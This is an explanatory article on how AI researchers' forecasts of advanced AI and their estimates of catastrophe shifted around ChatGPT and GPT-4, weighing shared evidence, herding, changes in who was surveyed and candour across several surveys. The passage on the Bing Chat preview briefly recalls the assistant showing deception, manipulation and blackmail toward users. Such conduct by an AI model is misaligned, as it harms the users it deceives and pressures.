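# Why AI safety researchers' timelines and risk estimates moved together in 2022 and 2023

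## The releases, the estimates and four possible explanations

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of them estimate when AI will match or exceed human abilities across the board and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of GPT-4 in March 2023, many of these researchers began to expect such AI sooner, and some raised their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. They may have learned something important about AI. They may also have been influenced by one another, new people may have joined the group, or members may have begun to say openly what they had thought for years. If these last three explanations account for the shift, it is much weaker evidence about AI itself than it appears to be.

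### Timelines and p(doom)

In AI safety, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over when some defined level of advanced AI will arrive. Most people quote only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, which doesn't show how much probability they give to 2030 or to never.

Timelines differ in the level of AI they forecast, as well as in the year. The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, count HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. A respondent who answers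 "2047" is therefore not predicting what will happen to anyone's job that year. When the researchers asked about every occupation instead of every task, the answers were about seventy years later. Individuals who give timelines in interviews and blog posts mostly talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term with no agreed definition.

A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), describes it as shorthand for a best guess and notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Among the estimates Axios collects, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives 10% to 25%, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun considers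 doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

Isaac King points out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that two people with different risk estimates may be disagreeing about any of several questions: whether language models can lead to AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly become far more intelligent than humans, or whether anyone could reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend.

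The estimates also come from several different groups. The AI Impacts surveys cover researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals, whether or not they work on safety. Safety researchers tend to post their estimates on forums or mention them in interviews. Other estimates come from hobbyist and professional forecasters and from the heads of AI companies. A shift among conference authors is, by itself, weak evidence of a shift among safety researchers, and the evidence on the two groups differs greatly in quality.

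It is tempting to treat a short timeline and a high p(doom) as two readings of one underlying worry. They are separate quantities, and a comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests a good way to see it: split p(doom) into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. Leaving aside disasters that weaker AI might cause, and fixing a deadline *T*:

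p(doom by *T*) = p(AGI by *T*) × p(doom by *T*, given AGI by *T*)

Evidence about timelines cannot replace evidence about p(doom), because the same shift in timelines can change p(doom) a little or a lot, depending on the deadline. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and thinks that, if it does, the chance of doom by then is 10%. Her p(doom) for the century is 9%. A new model impresses her, she moves her median from 2060 to 2045, and her chance of AGI by 2100 rises to 95%. Her p(doom) rises to 9.5%, a change too small to notice in a survey. But if the deadline is 2035, and her chance of AGI by then rises from 10% to 30% while her conditional probability stays at 10%, her p(doom) triples from 1% to 3%, even though she thinks AGI is no more dangerous than before. Her conditional probability might change too. Less time before AGI means less time to make it safe, which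 raises that probability, while a public that takes the danger seriously lowers it.

### The releases

Three releases in spring 2022 preceded the better-known ones. Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), on 4 April in Narang and Chowdhery's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (2022). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), treats PaLM as support for the belief that researchers could improve language models just by training them on more data. The report dates DALL-E 2, OpenAI's system for making pictures from text, to 13 April and DeepMind's Gato to 12 May. Gato was a single system that could control a robot, play games, caption images and write text.

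OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Within months it had 100 million monthly users, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. The launch largely widened access. It gave most of the public their first chance to talk with a capable language model, but people at OpenAI had already had access to much of that capability for months.

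On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) opened a preview of its Bing search engine with a built-in chat assistant. Some early conversations with it turned strange and hostile. In an essay that spring, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalled deception, manipulation and blackmail, though he did not think these were the most worrying kinds. Unlike most of these releases, Bing Chat was more relevant to how dangerous AI might be than to how fast it was advancing.

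GPT-4 followed on 14 March, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). In its announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI said the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 was less capable than people in many real-world situations. It also said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss (a measure of its prediction errors) by extrapolating from models trained with one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

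Later in 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety each released a widely publicised open letter on AI safety. These letters complicate matters because everybody sees a letter at the same time, as with a product launch, but they mostly learn from it what other people think.

Grace and colleagues ran one AI Impacts survey from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and the next from 5 to 24 October 2023. ChatGPT, Bing Chat, GPT-4 and the letters all came out between the two surveys, so they could have changed the answers. PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato were already public when the first survey began, so they could explain a change between the surveys only if respondents were slow to take them in.

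### The common account

Carlsmith described a pattern in which a company releases a system such as GPT-4, people try it and find it better than the last one, and many who had not worried about AI become much more worried. In the common account of 2022 and 2023, this happened across the whole field, and everyone grew more worried at once when the models came out.

Each part of the stretched version needs testing. Carlsmith was writing about people who had not worried before, whereas safety researchers had worried for years. "More worried" combines timelines and p(doom), which the surveys suggest is a mistake, since the median date for HLMI moved thirteen years closer between 2022 and 2023 with no matching rise in the probability of catastrophe. "At once" suggests a common cause but leaves that cause unspecified.

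A revision is the change in one person's estimate between two dates. Observing one requires asking the same person twice, but most of the available evidence compares the averages of two groups instead. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Independent impression* defines its subject as a belief that someone forms without deferring to the beliefs of others. Such a belief may draw on other people's arguments, but not on the mere fact that they hold the view. An all-things-considered belief also takes that fact into account.

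The gap between the two can be large. In a public question session in June 2024, Hinton put p(doom) above 50% as his independent impression, and at 10% to 20% after allowing for what others thought. The range Axios printed for him in 2026 matches the second estimate. Anyone who lists that figure as a separate opinion counts other people's opinions twice.

### Four ways to move an average

Before a major release, five hypothetical researchers give median years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that average 2060. When the field is surveyed again a year later, the average is 2050. Here are four ways that could happen.

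| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2080 | 2060 |
| After: shared evidence | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2050 |
| After: herding | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2055 | 2060 | 2050 |
| After: composition change | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2030 (Finn, in Eva's place) | 2050 |
| After: more candour | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2050 |

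**Shared evidence** is information that many judges see at the same time. Suppose all five try the new model at home, talk to nobody about it, and conclude that HLMI is ten years closer than they had thought. They reached their conclusions separately, but they could all be wrong in the same direction if the model is more impressive in conversation than in real work.

**Herding** means that estimates move together because people respond to one another's estimates. In the table, Ana has not changed her mind. The release has unsettled the other four, but they have no time to study it. They reason that Ana has expected this sort of thing longest and probably knows best, so each moves halfway towards her estimate. This is deference, which means moving towards an estimate because of who holds it. Deference can be sensible, since Ana may really know best, but the group no longer learns what Ben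 or Eva could have noticed for themselves. An information cascade is an extreme case, in which people speak in turn and the later ones rationally ignore their own information and copy the earlier ones. The spread of opinion in this row also halves, from forty years to twenty, although real herding need not follow such a neat pattern.

**Composition change** can shift a survey's results without anyone changing their mind. Eva has left for another field and does not answer the second survey. Finn, who took up AI safety because of ChatGPT, answers it and expects HLMI in 2030. This could have affected the real surveys, because the 2022 round drew on two conferences and the 2023 round on six publication venues, with nearly four times as many respondents. Grace and colleagues found that people from the four added venues held similar opinions to people from the original two, so the added venues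 probably explain little of the thirteen-year shift. Nobody can run that check on the loosely defined group of prominent people worried about AI. That group grew when Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public in 2023, whether or not those already in it changed their estimates.

A change in **what people are willing to say** could also explain the whole shift. Suppose the five had already believed the earlier dates in private, but each had added ten years in public because a date like 2030 made them sound like cranks. After ChatGPT it no longer did, so they dropped the extra years. Each person's published numbers would then be identical to those in the shared-evidence row. Telling the two explanations apart would require some record of what people thought in private, not just their public statements.

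The wish to persuade can also affect the probabilities people state in public. The same commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* observed that stated probabilities tended to rise after many people had dismissed the older argument that even a tiny chance of AI destroying an enormous future justifies great effort to prevent it. After that, anyone who wanted to persuade others needed a probability that was not tiny. This is one person's conjecture, and the commenter granted that researchers could fairly claim to have updated on the new abilities of language models, but it is a reason not to assume that candour explains every change in what people say.

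All four explanations could be true at once. Ana may study GPT-4 closely while Ben and Chloe follow her lead, Dev stops hedging in interviews and Finn joins the group.

### Why the explanation matters

Suppose forty researchers all expect HLMI by 2040. If each of them reached that view alone, from different work and different reasoning, a mistake by one is unlikely to recur in the others, and their agreement should change an outsider's view a lot. If thirty-nine of them copied the fortieth, the outsider has one person's judgement and the others' trust in it. That trust is some evidence, since they may have good grounds for it, but it is a much weaker reason to believe in 2040. Real groups lie somewhere between these cases, and it is possible to estimate how many independent judges such a group is worth. Forty people who never speak to one another are also worth fewer than forty independent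 judges if they all read the same bar-exam result and make too much of it.

The other two explanations call for different responses. If the average moved because different people were in the field, an outsider has learned who joined and should ask whether the newcomers know anything that established researchers do not. If it moved because researchers became more candid, the outsider should take the new figures more seriously than the old ones, but should not treat the shift as a sign that the experts learned anything from the release.

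Much of this uncertainty would disappear if people said whether their number was an initial impression or took other people's views into account. *EA Concepts: Share Impressions Before Credences*, a short guide from the effective altruism movement, recommends that people in a group discussion share their initial impressions even after they have moved away from them, so that everyone can draw on what each person has seen. The figures that Axios collected are not labelled this way. Axios reports that Elon Musk puts his p(doom) at around 20%, but a reader cannot tell whether he worked that out himself or settled on it after hearing what others had said.

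## Repeated surveys: what moved and what did not

Interviews and blog posts rarely show what the same people would have answered a year earlier, so surveys that repeat their questions are a better way to track change. AI Impacts ran such a survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time emailing people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the 2022 round as a rerun of the first, with almost identical questions and authors from the same two conferences. The wording hardly changed in 2023 either, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The series covers AI researchers in general, and there is much less evidence about safety researchers.

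Grace and colleagues report the first three rounds. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio gives the fourth round's main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
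| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Share wanting AI safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

None of these dates is simply the middle respondent's answer. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, such as the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves:

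F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent *i*'s probability that HLMI is feasible by year *t*, and the headline date is the year in which the average, F̄(t), reaches 50%. When people disagree widely, the average curve climbs slowly, so a small change in probabilities moves the 50% date a long way. Suppose one researcher is nearly sure of HLMI by 2035 and another is nearly sure that it won't come before 2090. Their average stays close to 50% between those years, and a slight change in either one's estimate could move the date by decades. The answers can also be combined in other ways. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that Tom Adamczewski had reworked the 2023 data and released his code, so anyone can check how much the results depend on the method.

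### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, by thirteen years in the about fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and by another five in the fourteen months after that. The largest jump came in the interval that contains ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the date kept moving afterwards at less than half the pace.

The jump is unlikely to be due to chance. Half of the respondents were asked about fixed probabilities ("in what year would you give this a 50% chance?") and half about fixed years ("what chance would you give this within 20 years?"). Grace and colleagues tested the difference between 2022 and 2023 in the first group and found it statistically significant (p = .0001).

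The dates also depend heavily on which of the two versions people were given. In 2023, people who got fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, and people who got fixed years reached it in 34. The wording of the question therefore makes a bigger difference than ChatGPT, GPT-4 and everything else that happened that year. It can't explain the shift between surveys, though, because the researchers used both versions in both rounds. Even the longer 2023 estimate, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years for both versions combined.

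The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, a much smaller shift than in the year with a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues also asked about particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a hit artist's new one. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. These dates had less room to move, since respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years. Still, researchers don't seem to have concluded that everything was about to happen.

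The forecast date for full automation of labour moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, compared with thirteen for the date when machines can do every task. But the full automation date had moved 28 years in the other direction between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues find the gap between the two milestones surprising, because being able to do every task is very nearly the same as being able to do every job, and they don't know what explains it. Dates beyond 2100 that swing by decades in both directions are a poor guide to how much anyone has learned, so the direction of the 2023 change is more informative than its size.

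Some reports of these surveys give the number of years until the forecast date instead of the date itself, which makes the change look larger. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. (That early write-up put the 2022 date at 2059, and the later paper has 2060.) Portfolio reports that the wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight of those 27 years had passed, and the other 19 were a change in the forecast.

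The charts show a band around each year's average forecast, which indicates how precisely that average is known. The 2023 band is narrower than the 2022 one because more people answered. Quadrupling a sample roughly halves such a band even if people disagree exactly as much as before. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower band does not mean researchers converged on one view, so it is not evidence of herding.

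### The probability of catastrophe

Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The share given to the worst outcome is therefore close to a probability of doom given AGI, and a shorter timeline need not change it.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. A fall in the mean with no change in the median implies that the people with high estimates had become fewer or less extreme. Respondents hadn't clearly become more optimistic, because the mean probability of an extremely good outcome also fell slightly. The October 2023 responses show no sign that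 machine-learning authors had become more frightened that spring.

The question about five kinds of long-run outcome may be a clumsy way to measure fear of extinction, so each respondent also got one of three direct questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods points out that everyone therefore considered such outcomes twice. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same result caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The third, new in 2023, added a 100-year limit to the general version.

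In 2023, 47% of those who got the general version of the question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% for the loss-of-control version and 41% for the version with a time limit. The 51% figure is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so nobody should think it more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and chance could explain a four-point gap. That is a good reason not to read much into a change of a few points from one year to the next.

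The direct questions are also weak evidence about 2022, when only 149 people answered the general version. They are more useful for the next interval, where the claim that medians didn't move needs qualifying. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the general question with an audience at Harvard, gives the 2023 results as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 people. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

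The median doubled in fourteen months, but a small shift in answers can produce that change. People answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose 7%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. That is roughly what happened. Weighting the three versions by their number of respondents, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023. In 2024 the share was 51%. The rise is probably real, since the mean also went up, but it is small, and it came after the year in which researchers are said to have changed their minds.

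The disagreement within each round is much larger than any of these changes. Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The middle half of the estimates therefore spans a twenty-five-fold range, and Hanania fairly concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

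Answers to the other safety questions changed at much the same time. The share of researchers who wanted AI safety research to have more priority rose by nineteen points between 2016 and 2022, then by two points in each later round. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. So AI researchers became more concerned, but mostly before ChatGPT came out. Most also continued to attribute other people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research (59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023).

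The share of respondents who wanted a slowdown did not grow either. In 2023, 35% said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, compared with 34% in 2024. Within that group, the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, so a small minority may have come to want a sharper slowdown.

### Who answers

These surveys record only the views of people who reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an illustrated summary of the 2023 round, objected that only 15% of those invited had taken part and that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. Portfolio reports that in 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 answers, a lower response rate of about 10%. After the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 answers remained.

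Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates. This makes bias from things like career stage less likely, but worried people may still have replied more often than relaxed ones with similar careers. Such a bias would be a serious problem for estimating what the average AI researcher thinks. It matters less for measuring the change between rounds, because a constant bias cancels out when one round is subtracted from another.

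Response bias could explain the thirteen-year shift only if the kind of person who replies had changed. If ChatGPT and the open letters had made worried researchers keener to take part in 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome should have risen, but it fell. An influx of new respondents who expected HLMI soon and were relaxed about it would fit the results better, though nobody has shown that this happened.

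The later rounds may be biased the other way. The researchers who ran the 2024 survey think it probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample. If those people expect HLMI sooner than academics do, under-representing them makes the shift since 2022 look smaller than it was.

### Three surveys of people who work on AI risk

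Nobody has surveyed safety researchers repeatedly in the same way. The surveys of people who work on AI risk were one-offs, some from before ChatGPT and others from long after it, so comparing them may not show how views changed.

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and strategy, mainly about which kinds of AI catastrophe were most likely. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies. The latest survey, from February 2026, covers people invited to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leading figures in AI safety and other work on threats to humanity's survival, and 59 respondents agreed to have their answers shared.

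Both Bensinger and the summit's organisers asked for the probability of something terrible:

| | May 2021 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 44 of about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and similar places | 59 people attending an invitation-only summit |
| What would happen | The future's value is "drastically less than it could have been" | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment |
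| Because of | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | Any cause |
| By when | No deadline | 2100 |
| Median | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | About 40% | 34% |

Although the estimates fall over five years that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they can't show whether safety researchers became more or less worried, because the two columns count different outcomes. A future in which humanity survives comfortably but wastes most of its potential counts only in the left-hand column, and a nuclear war that kills everyone counts only in the right-hand one. One summit respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the effects of technological progress, and gave nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation as the example. The same 44 people who answered Bensinger's question in the table gave a median of 20% on his other question, about a future spoiled by too little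 technical safety research.

Respondents to the same survey interpreted its questions differently. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% but said the figure would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. At the summit, one person put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely and might not even be bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humanity had deliberately handed control to AIs that shared its values. When interpretations differ this much, a five-point change in the median is uninformative.

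Who is surveyed matters at least as much. When the Harvard researchers put nearly the same question as AI Impacts to the audience of a public event on AI risk, the median answer before the event fell in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey. The researchers attribute the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to a small change in wording, the use of bands instead of free answers, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. People who choose to spend an evening or a career on AI risk already have different views from other people, so a change in who is invited can easily affect the results more than people changing their minds.

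There is even less to compare on timelines, which Bensinger didn't ask about. At the summit, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with half of the answers between 2031 and 2036. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to take over more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, which is an easier standard than HLMI. Several respondents said that manual work made their dates later, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Part of the nine-year gap between the summit's median and the 2042 in AI Impacts' latest round therefore comes from the different definitions, and part probably comes from the fourteen months between the two surveys.

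The narrow spread of the summit results is more interesting than the date. One commenter compared them with the 2023 AI Impacts data, in which the dates by which researchers gave full automation a 50% chance ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120 for the middle half of respondents. He thought the results differed mainly because the surveys covered different people. Another reader credited the summit survey's more practical definition. Herding would also produce a narrow spread, as would inviting people who already agreed, and a single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

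In the summit data, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of extinction or disempowerment, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between a person's AGI year and their risk estimate was −0.25, so differences in timelines were associated with only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. If both estimates reflected one underlying worry, the correlation would be much stronger. But it compares different people at one moment, and the two estimates may move together more closely when one person changes their mind.

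### What the early surveys suggest about candour

Bensinger's survey also bears on whether people had been hiding their real views before 2022. He published the answers without names, and a commenter who kept a database of published risk estimates found that the survey's results ranked around fourth highest among some fifteen estimates. This surprised the commenter, because most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. He considered explanations such as differences in wording or timing, but none seemed large enough, and he said he was still confused.

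Another researcher replied that people might feel some pressure not to give alarming numbers in public. On a couple of occasions, the researcher had given uncharacteristically low numbers to people who might be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI within ten years, and had noticed this afterwards. The researcher had felt uneasy about giving honest figures even in the August 2020 survey, for fear of seeming weird or making the community seem weird, but had given them anyway.

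This evidence is anecdotal, and the anonymous group may have been more pessimistic than the people who publish estimates. But it dates from before ChatGPT, when nobody had a reason to revise their account of what they used to believe. If some researchers were publicly understating their estimates in 2021, part of any later rise in public estimates would come from their no longer doing so.

### The argument over the summit

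The summit's organisers presented the results as the views of leaders and key thinkers, and a critic objected to how they had produced the agreement. He said they invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the cluster's most central figures, polled them, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. He guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. His main example was that 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power, which several widely read memos had argued for. The organisers had called this one of the strongest results.

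An organiser agreed that the guest list was skewed, which he thought was inevitable for a meeting about existential risk. He only partly accepted the criticism of the memos. He said the organisers had recommended some at the start but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended ones did poorly. He thought it likely that many people had filled in the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though he admitted he didn't have complete data. Many would also have thought about these questions long before the event.

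Both may be right about the memos, and comparing the answers of people who replied early with those of people who replied late could settle the matter. The objection about selection is harder to answer. Another commenter added that it probably applies to timelines too, though less than to risk, because people who think AGI is very far off have less reason to go into AI safety and so are less likely to become leaders in the field. A further critic objected more to the averaging than to which camps were invited. He thought that each camp has only a few real thought leaders and that a gathering this large mixes their answers with those of people who mostly follow them, which would mean the 59 answers represent rather fewer than 59 independent opinions.

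The memo dispute concerned priorities, and none of the critics claimed the reading had changed anyone's estimate of when AGI would arrive. But the same worry applies to any estimate people give after spending time with those they most respect. The organisers didn't ask for independent impressions, so their figures probably mix those with all-things-considered beliefs.

A later study of AI-risk experts does little to fill the gap between 2021 and 2026. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and elsewhere collected the judgements of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's trade-press report on the study, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses,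 or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these percentages can't be used as estimates of p(doom).

The experts in that study also used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise over several rounds. This is a sensible way to reach a considered judgement, and anonymity reduces the pressure to follow famous names. But the final-round answers shouldn't be counted as independent opinions, because the method is designed to let experts influence one another. Even after three rounds, the experts hadn't settled on a common fear. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most frequent choice among each expert's top three concerns, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

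### Asking the same people twice

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so the shift from 2060 to 2047 doesn't measure how much any individual changed their mind. A panel asks the same people the same questions repeatedly, so it tracks individual revisions. As long as nobody joins or leaves the panel, a shift in its answers can't be due to a change in who was surveyed.

Similar averages in two surveys can hide a change among the people who answered both. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey sent both to new people and to participants in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The new respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2058 that the paper gives for the 2016 survey. But the 2016 participants who answered again had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, fourteen years later.

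The example also has weaknesses. People who answer a second time may be unusual, and the new respondents got a somewhat different definition, which covered almost all economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data unsuitable for direct comparison with its own because of such changes in wording. But the change within the recontacted group doesn't depend on comparing them with anyone else. If individuals could move fourteen years while the average stayed the same, then when the average moved thirteen years, individuals may have moved by much more or much less than that.

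The best current panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records, and they answer new questions every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which members again forecast when AGI will arrive.

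The institute defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. These dates are earlier than they would be without that assumption. A panellist who holds both of the experts' median views gives AGI by 2050 a 40% probability (80% × 50%), so she would put the probability at 50% only for a date some years after 2050.

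Two groups with very different training thus gave dates three years apart, while the summit's attendees, answering two months before the wave began, gave dates about fifteen years earlier than either. Definitions explain some of the difference, though the direction of their effect isn't obvious. The LEAP bar is higher for office work, but it leaves out the physical jobs that several summit respondents said made their dates later. The results strongly suggest that who is asked matters more than the month in which they are asked. Other LEAP results support this. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts, and the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies.

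LEAP can also record risk estimates from the same people. In late spring 2026, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. If it repeats that question alongside the one on AGI, researchers will be able to see whether panellists who bring their dates forward also raise their probability of disaster. The institute publishes its results as it goes, so panellists can read what the others said last time, and opinions that start out independent may not stay that way.

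The panel started too late to show how views changed in 2022 and 2023. It is a monthly survey that reached its eighth wave in spring 2026, so it has no answers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Asking its members now what they believed in October 2022 can't replace those answers, because they already know about the release.

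## Dated statements and forecasting platforms: when the shift happened

A few people left records at the time by posting an estimate and later replacing it. Forecasting websites also store their users' predictions day by day. These records cover far fewer people than the surveys, and those people aren't a random sample, but the records show when estimates changed, to the month or even the day. According to these records, the shift began in the first half of 2022, well before ChatGPT.

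### People who posted both numbers

Ajeya Cotra gave the most detailed account of the shift. In 2020 Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a report known as Bio Anchors. It used the human brain as a guide to how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did), then projected when somebody could afford that much. Her median estimate for its arrival was 2050. By 3 August 2022 she had moved it to 2040, as Stein-Perlman reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She calculated that an increase of this size was the right response to evidence three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

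Most of that evidence was her own further thinking. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a change in what she was forecasting. She had pictured transformative AI as AI that could do almost all remote work, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because AI that sped up AI research would soon lead to AI that could do the rest. If humans would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the work ten times faster would cut that to one year. She had also decided that the first such systems wouldn't need to learn new skills efficiently, which made them cheaper to train.

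The fifth and sixth items on her list were the continued success of larger models and surprisingly fast progress on some benchmarks. The last was an error. She had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She had assumed that this amount doubles every two and a half years, so the correction was worth about eight years of hardware progress (log₂ 9.4 × 2.5 ≈ 8). The correction moved her median earlier by less than that, because growing budgets and better algorithms were also bringing the date closer. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later Astral Codex Ten retrospective, concludes that most of the report's assumptions have held up but its original date has not.

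Cotra also described the social pressures on her. Most of her social circle already believed in short timelines, and for two years people had constantly told her that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. She thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have called them too short. But she was also tempted to revise her timelines too little, because a large revision would make her earlier views look unreasonable. She didn't know how to correct for any of these pressures.

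Matthew Barnett was more sceptical at first. In April 2022 he offered to bet against people with short timelines, and he was known on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, for expecting AI to take a long time. In *Updating my AI timelines*, posted that December, he gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI, defined by a year in which the world economy grows more than 30%. He didn't give his earlier median, but said his intuition had suggested much later dates.

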